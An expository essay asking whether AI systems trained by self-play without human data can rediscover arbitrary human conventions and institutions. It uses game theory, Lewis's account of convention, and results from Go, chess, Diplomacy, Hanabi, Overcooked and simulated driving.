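# Can learning from scratch rediscover historically contingent human institutions?

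## What it would mean to rediscover an institution

Human institutions are lasting systems of connected norms, roles and procedures, such as property, courts and marriage. Circumstances seem to force some of their features. For example, any group that stores food through a winter has to settle who may eat it. Other features look like accidents, such as the horsehair wigs that barristers wear in English criminal courts, which no one thinks are necessary for a fair verdict. These features are historically contingent, meaning that they depend on past events that could have gone differently, so a rerun of history might not produce them.

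This old distinction matters to artificial intelligence because some researchers want to build systems that learn everything from their own experience, without human data. They expect those systems to work out much of what humanity has, possibly including how to govern and how to run an economy. The opposing claim is that such a learner could recover an institution's purpose but not the form a particular society gave it. On this view, it might well learn to punish cheats but would not come up with the English jury. How much the two sides disagree depends a lot on what "rediscover" means, which people tend to leave vague.

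### The bitter lesson and learning from scratch

Much of the confidence in the optimistic view comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward). Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in, by a wide margin.

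Sutton's explanation is that a researcher on a single project has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding expert knowledge is the obvious way to improve the program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years far more of it is available. By then the expert knowledge has made the program complicated in ways that stop it from using the extra power. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with search and self-play (training in which a program's opponents are copies of itself). In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton names two techniques that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

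The essay's second claim bears more directly on social life. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write them down. They should build in only the methods by which a system can find and capture that complexity. He wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". His examples of what to leave out are space, objects, symmetries and "multiple agents". Read literally, this rules out giving a system a theory of how agents deal with one another, such as a theory of fairness, ownership or authority.

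In 2019 Sutton objected to knowledge that researchers put in by hand, but not to data that people produce. His speech example counts learning from huge training sets as a victory for the general methods, and those sets were recordings of people talking. A system that learned its manners from a million hours of film would arguably be consistent with the essay. His position now looks stricter. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the page for a podcast episode about their new company Oak Lab, gives the goal as agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". How far the lesson applies to social knowledge is disputed.

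Learning from scratch means that training starts from random behaviour and uses no record of what humans did or wrote, such as text, driving logs or expert games. People still write the simulator, choose the reward and decide which actions the agents can take, and those choices can build in an institution. For example, a designer might give the agents an action that takes ten coins from another agent and puts them in a common pot. If the agents learn to use it on thieves, they have discovered a use for fines, but the designer invented the fine.

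### What David Silver has said

The most prominent attempt to do this at scale is by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players. In April 2025, he and Sutton wrote a paper on what they called the era of experience. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, the paper predicted that experience would become the main source of improvement in AI and far outgrow the human data used to train today's systems. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London.

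In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, David Silver said a superintelligence should discover for itself "new forms of science or technology or government or economics". He called human data "a kind of fossil fuel" that provides an amazing shortcut, and compared a system that learns for itself to a renewable source. According to the same interview, his company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

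In a June 2026 press release from Google Cloud (2026), its computing supplier, Ineffable says it wants to build a "superlearner" that gets all knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills, without relying on human data. The company expects this system to work out humanity's most important achievements again by itself and then go beyond them. Its examples are mathematics, language, technology and science. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, add in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pre-training (the long first stage in which a language model learns from human text) and no imitation. This would be learning from scratch on any reasonable definition, but so far it is only a plan. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) was still reporting who would run the company's computing and research engineering.

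The two statements don't quite match. Silver mentions government and economics in his interview, but the company's list omits them. More importantly, he spoke of *new* forms of government, while the company speaks of rediscovering. A system that devised a voting procedure nobody had ever thought of would fulfill Silver's remark without rediscovering anything. Neither statement commits him to the view that a superlearner would arrive at a particular existing institution, such as the House of Lords.

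Language, however, is on the company's list, and a language consists largely of conventions that could have been different. English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien", and neither word suits the animal better. Presumably the company expects its system to develop a language, and does not expect that language to be English. To "rediscover language" could therefore mean developing some language, which might be feasible, or developing a specific existing one, which is very unlikely.

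In his best-known argument, Silver asks the reader to imagine a large language model released into a world where everyone believes that the earth is flat. Unable to interact with the real world, the model would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code, while a system that could learn about the world for itself might find out the truth. The argument works for the shape of the earth because that shape doesn't depend on what people write about it, and a learner could check it by observing ships and shadows.

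People shake hands in some places and bow in others. The right greeting in Osaka depends entirely on what people there do, so a learner couldn't infer it from physical evidence, as it could infer the Earth's shape from ships and shadows. It could go there and watch, and Silver might count that as experience. But it would then be learning from human behaviour, which a system trained without human data is supposed to do without.

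### Norms and conventions

A norm is a shared pattern of behaviour backed by sanctions, which are penalties or shows of disapproval that others impose on people who break it. Queuing is a norm because people who push in get stared at or told off.

A convention is slightly different, and the standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to explain how language could rest on convention when the first speakers could hardly have met to agree on what words meant. He argued that conventions can arise without agreement, from recurring situations in which people want to match what others do.

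One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back at once, they got the engaged tone, and if both waited, the call was not reconnected. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited, though the opposite habit would have worked too.

Put in steps, Lewis's definition starts with a population that faces the same kind of situation again and again, and with some regularity in how its members behave there. The regularity is a convention when:

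- (nearly) everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- everyone prefers to conform, provided that the others do;
- some other regularity was available which people would have preferred to follow, had the others followed that one.

All of this also has to be common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The last condition on the list makes conventions arbitrary. Lewis thought the phrase "arbitrary convention" redundant, since a practice with no possible alternative would not be a convention.

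Norms and conventions overlap but are not the same. The Oberlin habit needed no enforcement, because anyone who broke it only lost their own phone call. A thief, however, gains even when everybody else is honest, and perhaps gains most then, so without sanctions or conscience people tend to stop following a rule against stealing. Many rules are partly norm and partly convention, and institutions almost always are. A court's functional core is ending disputes before they become feuds, a problem that any group of quarrelling people would face. The wigs belong to its arbitrary part, which could have been different with little or no loss.

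Whether a feature could be changed with little or no loss is a matter of degree, and much of the argument depends on where one draws the line. Wigs are clearly arbitrary. The number of jurors is probably close to arbitrary within some range, since a jury of eleven would do about as well as one of twelve, but a jury of five hundred would not. The judge's role is harder to classify, because lawyers have long argued over whether it works better for the judge to investigate the case or to referee between two lawyers. An optimist about learning from scratch can accept the distinction between arbitrary and functional features and still say that fewer features are arbitrary than it seems.

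### A game with two right answers

A simple game shows why the arbitrary part of an institution is hard for a learner. Strangers A and B meet, and each must choose whether to offer a hand or bow before seeing what the other does. Each gets 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

| | B shakes | B bows |
|---|---|---|
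| **A shakes** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A bows** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. If both people shake hands, either one's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to a bow, so both shaking is an equilibrium. Both bowing is also an equilibrium, for the same reason, and gives the same payoffs. Choosing which side of the road to drive on has the same structure.

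In a third equilibrium, each person picks at random with even odds, so they match half the time and average half a point. This equilibrium is fragile. If 51% of a large population happens to shake, shaking earns 0.51 on average and bowing earns 0.49. People who learn from results drift towards shaking, which widens the gap until everyone shakes. If 51% had happened to bow instead, everyone would end up bowing.

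So an observer who knows the payoffs and has unlimited computing power can predict that the population will settle on one greeting, but not which one, because the payoffs are the same for both. More computation may help the learners agree faster, but it gives them no reason to choose one greeting over the other. If the learning method treats the two actions alike and starts at random, each greeting should win about half of all runs, and two populations trained separately will match half the time. With ten equally good greetings, they match one time in ten. Real institutions have many such details. If an institution has ten of them, each an independent choice between two equal options, a second population would reproduce all ten about once in 1,024 attempts.

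Competing customs are rarely equally good. Suppose bowing spreads fewer colds, so that two people who bow get 2 points each while two who shake still get 1. Both customs are still equilibria, because anyone who switches alone gets 0. But shaking now scores higher only when more than two thirds of people already shake, rather than more than half. If the starting share is equally likely to be anything from none to all, bowing becomes the custom in two thirds of runs. As its advantage grows, the random starting point matters less.

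That supports the optimists, since a custom that looks arbitrary may have some small advantage that a patient learner would pick up and an anthropologist would miss. But a human society can be stuck in the worse equilibrium. A learner starting from scratch would then fail to rediscover what the humans do if it was good enough to find the better one.

### Three standards of rediscovery

Saying that a system has rediscovered a human institution could mean that it solved the same problem, arrived at the same kind of rule, or arrived at the same specific rule. These are very different achievements, as greetings show.

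**The agents solve the same problem.** When two people approach each other, each needs to know that the other has noticed them and means no harm. A population of simulated agents meets this standard if its members reliably establish this before they interact. They could do it by flashing a light, or by stopping two metres apart for a second. Humans need not recognise the signal as a greeting, as long as it makes encounters go better. An experimenter can test that by blocking the signal.

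**The same kind of rule appears.** Here the solution has to resemble the human one in structure. For greetings, that might mean a fixed gesture that both parties make at the start of a meeting, with a cold reception for anyone who omits it. Handshakes, bows and fist bumps all fit. Whether a solution counts depends on how narrowly the kind is described, since a loose enough description includes the flashing lights and a tight enough one leaves only the handshake. An experimenter who chooses the description after seeing what the agents do can almost always claim success, so the description has to come first.

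**The same particular rule appears.** Here the agents must arrive at the handshake itself, with right hands, a grip and a brief shake, or at the Japanese bow, which is deeper towards a senior. In the two-by-two game, a population settles on the handshake half the time, but only because the designer made it one of the two options. A single run that ends in handshakes is therefore uninformative. If 95 runs out of 100 ended that way, it would be evidence that something in the payoffs or the learning method favoured the handshake, and the next step would be to find it. If the designer supplied no options, agents without hands could not arrive at the handshake, and agents able to make thousands of gestures would be unlikely to.

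The bow's varying depth shows that function and form are not always easy to separate. A bow can mark rank more finely than a handshake can, so a population with steep ranks has some reason to prefer bowing. Learners in such a population might arrive at bowing more often than chance would predict, and might even have the junior party bow lower. It is harder to see why they would arrive at the exact angles in a Japanese etiquette manual.

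Silver's statements require at most the first two standards. A new form of government has to solve the problems that governments solve, but it need not resemble any existing one. The third standard matters if the finished system is to live among people. On Lewis's account, the reason to follow a convention is that others follow it, and once the system leaves its simulator, those others are human. A robot that has settled on a greeting with copies of itself would still have to learn that people in Osaka bow.

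## Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi: when self-play finds human play and when it does not

Board and card games test these claims more cleanly than greetings do. Their rules don't change, people have played them long enough to build up customs, and players have recorded many of their games. A researcher can therefore train a program that has never seen a human game and compare its play with the record. In Go and chess, such programs rediscovered much of what people had found. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, where a player needs other players' help, self-play produced programs that played very well with copies of themselves but often poorly with anyone else.

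### Corner sequences in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Over the centuries, players have developed joseki, standard corner exchanges that experts consider fair to both sides. Students memorize them. To an outsider, a joseki can look like etiquette, since both players seem to know what comes next.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) had no human joseki to copy. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started the program from random play. They supplied the rules, a way of scoring finished games, and the knowledge that the board is a grid that can be rotated or reflected without changing the game.

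A neural network took a position and output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search then ran 1,600 simulations of possible continuations per move and usually chose a stronger move than the network's first choice. The program played both sides of a whole game this way. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner, which made the search stronger in the next round of self-play.

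After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with much the same design that had first learned from human games.

Five common human joseki (standard corner sequences) appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games: the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, the 5-3 point press, the pincer 3-3 point, and "attach and draw back". Ten hours into training, the corner move it played most was still a weak one. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone deep in a corner where the opponent already has one. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and played that more often. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences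 that human beginners meet early on, only much later in training.

The five joseki are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers recorded the first time each one occurred, and a program that plays millions of games will play many sequences at least once. The 3-3 invasion is better evidence, since at that stage the program played it more than any other corner sequence. A test on professional games provides stronger evidence still. AlphaGo Zero's network gave its highest probability to the professional's move in 49.0% of positions, and the larger version did so in 51.3%. A network of the smaller design trained on human amateur games reached 54.3%. Since a position often has hundreds of legal moves, the networks trained without human games came surprisingly close to the one trained on them.

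This is rediscovery by the strictest standard set out earlier, because the sequence of moves is the same. But unlike a handshake, a joseki persists because a player who departs from it carelessly tends to lose territory, whoever the opponent is. A program can learn that through self-play.

### Four runs of the same chess program

AlphaZero applied the same approach to other games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it went from random play to superhuman strength within 24 hours, with no knowledge beyond the rules. Google DeepMind (2018) reported that in chess it had independently found common human openings and familiar ideas about king safety and pawn structure.

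*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tracked when human chess knowledge appeared during training. Over a million training steps, each one an update of the network, AlphaZero largely learned what the pieces are worth between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and its values settled close to the textbook ones. Recognisable openings followed between steps 25,000 and 60,000. When White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 legal replies. The untrained network gave the four standard replies a combined probability of 20%, the same as choosing at random, and by step 60,000 it gave them 80%.

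AlphaZero took a different route from humans, though, because its first moves became less varied over training while theirs became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves in bits of entropy, where 4.32 bits means that all 20 possible moves are equally likely. In the 135 recorded games they had from before 1800, the figure was 0.33, because nearly everybody advanced the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87. AlphaZero started at 4.32 and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three runs. Its training included deliberate random exploration, which raises those numbers, so the fall matters more than the final values.

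In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, White attacks a knight with a bishop on the third move. Black's two main replies are to bring out the other knight, which is called the Berlin defence, or to push a pawn to challenge the bishop. Chess theorists consider them about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two runs gave the Berlin 92.8% and 88.9% of their probability, and the other two gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%.

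So even in chess, accidents of training decide which of several roughly equal options a program settles on. Accidents also shaped human opinion. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level and it became fashionable.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's chess games also contain features absent from human games. The researchers then extracted some of AlphaZero's concepts as sets of example positions and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them, to see whether people could learn to apply the concepts.

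### Why an accidental preference costs nothing in chess

If one run of AlphaZero tends to play the Berlin and another tends to play the pawn move, the two can still play each other without trouble, because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses.

When the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y, the first player's average score is u(x, y) and the second player's is −u(x, y). Suppose two separate training runs end at the equilibria (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the first player from run one then meets the second player from run two.

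1. In run one, y₁ is the second player's best reply to x₁. Any other opponent does no better against x₁, which means the first player does no worse: u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁).
2. In run two, x₂ is the first player's best reply to y₂, so x₁ can't beat it there: u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂).
3. Together these give u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁). Swapping the two runs gives u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂), so all of these scores are equal.

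Meeting a stranger therefore does not change the score. Step 1 also holds against any opponent, including a human with peculiar habits, so x₁ guarantees a minimum score. Game theorists call a strategy with the best possible guarantee a minimax strategy, and in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium strategy is one.

The argument fails at step 1 in the greeting game. When one player switches from shaking hands to bowing, both players score less. Hurting yourself no longer helps the other player, so the guarantee does not hold.

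Even in chess, the guarantee covers programs that have reached an equilibrium, and real ones only get near it. It also sets only a minimum result, so a minimax player may win less against a weak human than a player who knows the mistakes humans tend to make. Still, a program that aims just to win in a game like Go or chess has little need to know what people do, so its success doesn't tell us much about customs that depend on other people following them.

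### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They start with three or four units each and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can move, stay put or support another unit, but a support order has no effect unless it exactly matches the order it supports. Most attacks need support, often from another player's unit. Players normally negotiate between turns, but "no-press" Diplomacy allows only the orders.

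The game is hard for a learning program partly because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders in a turn. Earlier Diplomacy programs got around this by starting from human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built one that didn't and named it DORA. It has two neural networks, one that estimates how well each player is doing in a position and one that proposes orders. Training proceeds as follows:

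1. In the current position, the proposal network suggests many sets of orders for each player, and DORA keeps the most likely few.
2. DORA treats the turn as a small game in which each player may pick only from those candidates, and it scores each outcome with the value network. It finds an approximate equilibrium by regret matching, a procedure that plays the small game over and over and leans towards the choices that would have done better so far.
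3. It then looks for moves that the proposal network missed. It takes a good candidate, picks a place on the map at random and changes the orders of the units around it. If the best of these altered sets would gain enough for its player, DORA adds it to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium.
4. Each player follows the equilibrium, with an occasional random choice among the candidates for the sake of exploration, and the game moves on.
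5. The training code adjusts the value network towards the equilibrium's value and the proposal network towards the equilibrium's choices. Then the loop starts again.

Step 3 matters because random guessing almost never finds a useful order. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which only two of Austria's possible actions would dislodge a French unit, and the chance of sampling either at random was roughly one in a million.

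The researchers first tried the method on France vs. Austria, a two-player version with the same map and rules. Top players of that version practised against DORA as much as they liked and then played 26 official games. DORA took an average score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. But a separate program trained solely to exploit DORA's weaknesses won 90.5% of its games against it. So DORA was some distance from a true minimax strategy, but close enough to beat strong humans.

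Each seven-player game pits one agent against six copies of another, so equal skill would give the lone agent a seventh of the points, about 14.3%. The table gives the lone agent's share. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs that learned from human games. HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play with an algorithm like DORA's, but without DORA's search for missed moves.

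| Lone agent | vs six DORA | vs six SearchBot | vs six DipNet | vs six HumanDNVI-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | – | 11.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% |
| **SearchBot** | 1.1% | – | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| **DipNet** | 0.0% | 0.8% | – | 0.1% |
| **HumanDNVI-NPU** | 3.2% | 36.3% | 45.6% | – |

A lone human-trained agent does very badly among six DORAs. A lone DORA among six human-trained agents gets more than an equal share of the score against DipNet, slightly less than an equal share against SearchBot, and almost nothing against HumanDNVI-NPU. This pattern is hard to explain by DORA simply being a mediocre player, because HumanDNVI-NPU, the strongest of the human-based agents, gets only 3.2% among six DORAs.

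Bakhtin and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that each population plays well within its own equilibrium and badly outside it. Two players who want to attack a third have to settle which of them attacks, which supports, and where. Several answers may work equally well, but only if both players choose the same one. Diplomacy is zero-sum overall, but it contains smaller games with the same structure as the choice between a handshake and a bow.

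DORA was also trained a second time from a different random start. One agent from the first run scored 7.5% among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% among six from the first. Both runs used the same method, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation. This is only one pair of runs, and this kind of learning is not guaranteed to converge in a seven-player game. But the result looks a lot like the split over the Ruy Lopez, except that here agents score poorly when they play among agents from the other run.

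Self-play without human data reached superhuman strength in six-player poker, so the number of players alone is probably not the problem in Diplomacy. Unlike poker players, Diplomacy players need each other's cooperation to make progress.

### Human games as an anchor

HumanDNVI-NPU suggests a remedy. It did best when the researchers stopped its training early and kept the network that proposed its orders fixed during training games, so that it continued to choose among moves a human might consider. With both changes, it took 36.3% of the points against six SearchBots.

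Later agents from the same laboratory, which is now part of Meta, turned this into a general rule. The agent maximises its expected score minus a penalty for straying from human play:

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the probability it gives each move, and τ is a policy that imitates human games. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. If Q(a) is the expected score of move a, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

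Suppose, with invented numbers, humans in some position choose plan L 80% of the time and plan R 20%, and λ is 0.1. If the plans score equally, the agent copies the human split. If R is better by 0.05 points, the agent plays R about 29% of the time, and if R is better by 0.3, about 83%. The agent keeps human habits that lose few points and drops those that lose many. This is roughly the distinction between the arbitrary part of an institution and its functional core, and λ sets the boundary between them.

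The approach worked with people. Meta's Diplodocus agents used it in no-press Diplomacy in 2022. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of the agents had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. Cicero, also from 2022, played the full game with negotiation. A language model trained on messages from human games wrote its messages, and a planner with the same kind of anchor chose its moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Researchers who build simulated drivers have since adopted the same method.

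Much of these agents' strength came from self-play. Human data doesn't explain it, since SearchBot had human data too. The agents mainly used the human games to learn which equilibrium people are in, which they couldn't learn from self-play.

### Hanabi and the lever nobody wants

In Hanabi, players win or lose as a team. The cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team has to build one stack per colour in rank order, for a maximum score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. They can give each other only a limited number of hints about colour or rank, so a good team uses each hint to convey more than its literal meaning.

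Self-play is very good at inventing such codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents could settle on a rule that the hint "blue" tells a partner to play the first card from the left. That works perfectly between copies of one agent, but a partner from another training run might think the hint was about blue cards.

Researchers test for private conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. An agent has them if it scores well with its own copies but badly in cross-play. The underlying problem is zero-shot coordination, which means doing well with a new partner on the first attempt.

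Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain their solution with a simple game. You and a stranger each pull one of ten identical levers without seeing the other's choice. The team gets 1 point if you pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because the levers are identical, you match one time in ten, as you would if you were each choosing from ten equally good greetings.

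If one lever pays only 0.9 instead of 1, two agents that learned together would never choose it, because they can agree on one of the nine that pay 1. Two strangers who each pick among those nine will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would get 0.9 by both choosing the odd lever, which is the only one that strangers can single out. It would still be the right choice if it paid 0.12, since that is more than the 0.11 they would average otherwise.

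Other-Play gets an agent to reason this way by preventing it from relying on arbitrary labels. The designer lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that change nothing important. In Hanabi any colour can stand in for any other, which gives 120 relabellings. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected score when agent 1 plays π¹ and agent 2 plays π². Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all the relabellings φ. In practice each agent sees its own random relabelling of every training game, so one agent's blue may be another's red. A convention such as "blue means play the leftmost card" then stops working, and the agents have to find hints that work even when their colours don't match.

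Hu and colleagues prove that when two players share no labels for states or actions and one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. In the lever experiment, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever and still earned 0.9 when paired with agents from other training runs. Self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed completely to coordinate with agents from other runs. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with agents from other runs and, in preliminary tests, with humans.

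It didn't solve the problem. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports these average scores for Other-Play in the three-player version, where separately trained teams struggle more than in the two-player one:

| Partners | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Copies of itself (self-play) | 23.98 |
| Agents from different runs (cross-play) | 17.36 |
| Clone Bot, which imitates human players | 12.18 |

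In Hanabi, an agent that plays almost perfectly with copies of itself loses more than a quarter of its points when paired with other agents trained by the same algorithm, and about half when paired with a human-like agent. The likely reason is that swapping colours removes only the conventions that depend on specific colours. The rule "a hint of any colour means play your newest card" works however the colours are relabelled, and so does the opposite rule, that the hint means keep that card, so two agents can still learn conflicting conventions.

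Off-Belief Learning goes further by having a first-level agent interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. Higher levels interpret moves as if they came from the level below, so conventions develop from literal meanings in a fixed order. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank considerably, and every level played better with Clone Bot than Other-Play did. This gives the optimists some support, because if conventions built from literal meanings fit better with human play, some human hinting habits may be less arbitrary than they look.

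None of these methods recovers an arbitrary human convention. Other-Play avoids such conventions, which is sensible when playing with a stranger. But when options are tied, as in the handshake game or Hu and colleagues' example of which side of the road to drive on, it can only choose at random. People often do better because they share a history. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a friend in New York if they had not agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station, although the payoffs did not favour it.

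### What newer work has added

AlphaGo Zero dates from 2017, Other-Play from 2020 and DORA from 2021, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The obstacle they ran into remains, because more computing power doesn't determine which of several equally good conventions people use.

One later response was to prepare agents for many conventions at once. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver meals in a cramped kitchen. The method trains one pair of agents after another. Each new pair has to do well together and badly with earlier pairs, which pushes it towards a different way of dividing the work.

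At first this rewarded sabotage. One agent would put a plate in an odd place as a secret signal, and if its partner didn't respond correctly, it would wreck the meal. This made two similar strategies look incompatible. The researchers stopped this by starting agents from situations that mixed both kinds of play, so that only real cooperation was rewarded. They then trained a single agent on the whole collection and report that it surpassed human-level performance when tested with people.

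That is a success without human data, at least in working smoothly with people. But a kitchen with one stove allows a limited number of sensible ways to share the work, so an agent that has practised most of them will probably have met the one its partner uses. It is less obvious how this approach would extend to something like contract law.

Other-Play depends on someone listing the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reduced the need for a human designer by having agents search for symmetries themselves, counting a relabelling if well-trained self-play agents score as well after it as before. The researchers compared 11 symmetries discovered in Hanabi with the full set of 120 colour swaps. Applying either set to trained agents just before they were paired with unfamiliar partners improved coordination in every population tested. This makes agents better at avoiding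 private codes, but gives them no way to guess the code a particular group of people uses.

Researchers have also begun to question the usual cross-play test. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust these algorithms are to details of implementation. The test pairs runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Such runs share code, network design and learning rates, and may play alike for that reason alone. Machines built by two different companies would share none of these, and a person would have even less in common with either machine.

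## Driving: traffic rules learned without human drivers

Road traffic falls between chess, which is purely competitive, and Hanabi, which is purely cooperative. Drivers have separate destinations, but almost all of them want to avoid crashes, which they do mostly by anticipating what others will do. Traffic rules also make it unusually easy to distinguish an institution's function from its arbitrary details. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* that driving on the left is no better or worse than driving on the right, but that having either rule prevents head-on collisions and lets everyone go faster. A learner might therefore discover that everyone should drive on the same side without discovering which side local drivers use.

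### Left and right in a small grid

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) tried a very simple version of this. Ten agents move around a grid, one square at a time. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and is then given another. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Each agent knows its own goal's location but sees other agents only when they are close. The researchers trained 20 separate groups for 800,000 episodes each, raising the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving.

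The rewards favoured neither side of the road, but some groups of agents learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Both kinds of group did well, but an agent moved from a left-driving group to a right-driving one, or the reverse, scored much lower with its nine new agents.

The researchers then asked how much a newcomer would need to see of a group's behaviour to fit in. They gave it a few observations, each recording a situation and what a member of the group did in it, and trained it to maximise

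reward from self-play + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the newcomer would take the observed action a in situation s, the sum runs over all the observations, and λ sets how much they count. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for the newcomer to adopt the group's side of the road. Its score then came close to that of an agent trained with the group from the start. Training on the 20 observations without self-play produced a bad driver, which suggests that the agent learned to drive through self-play and used the observations mainly to learn which side to drive on.

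That requires little, but the group it joined consisted of simulated agents trained by the same method. The technique assumes that the group has settled into an equilibrium, as these agents had. Human traffic, which includes tourists and delivery vans, fits that assumption less well.

In principle, even 20 observations are more than necessary, because choosing between two options takes only one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Other conventions require more information. In a second experiment, a speaker had to direct a listener to one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so identifying one group's code takes about 13 bits. Agents trained separately also failed to understand each other in this experiment, and the researchers again solved the problem by combining self-play with a fairly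 small number of observations.

*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) describes a method meant to further reduce the evidence an agent needs to adopt a group's convention. Its example is a French driver who arrives in England, sees that the cars keep left, and does the same without knowing what each English driver was reacting to. The method adds observations of actions without the situations that prompted them. With these, agents came closer to a group's convention given as few as two observations that paired an action with its situation. The researchers tested the method on communication and coordination tasks, not traffic, and they warn that an unrepresentative sample of actions would push the agent towards the wrong convention.

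### Bad eyesight and heavy traffic

The grid experiment produced a single rule, but Pal and colleagues looked for several, using a simulator with intersections, highways and road layouts from nuScenes, a dataset of real-world driving. A car got 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky driving and slow progress. Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and the researchers could make it unreliable by deleting a random share of the beams.

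Traffic rules appeared when the cars' sensors were poor and the road was busy. With a quarter or half of the sensor beams missing, cars kept to lanes more consistently than with perfect sensors, although with three quarters missing they failed to learn properly. When few cars shared an intersection, they learned to circle it as if it were a roundabout, but with eight, they crossed in two lanes on the right-hand side of the road. A car alone in the simulator had no reason to obey a traffic light, but cars obeyed the lights more as the researchers added cars or made the sensors worse.

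This is good evidence for the optimists because it shows why the rules appear. A driver who can't see what is coming from the side can rely on a light instead. Any group of drivers with imperfect eyesight and crowded roads would have trouble seeing cross traffic, whatever its history.

Pal and colleagues also measured right of way, meaning whether the first car to reach an intersection was the first to leave it. Their cars followed this rule 85.25% of the time, give or take 8.9 points. The cars kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for the human drivers in nuScenes. In a test with a crosswalk, most cars slowed and stayed more than six metres from the pedestrians.

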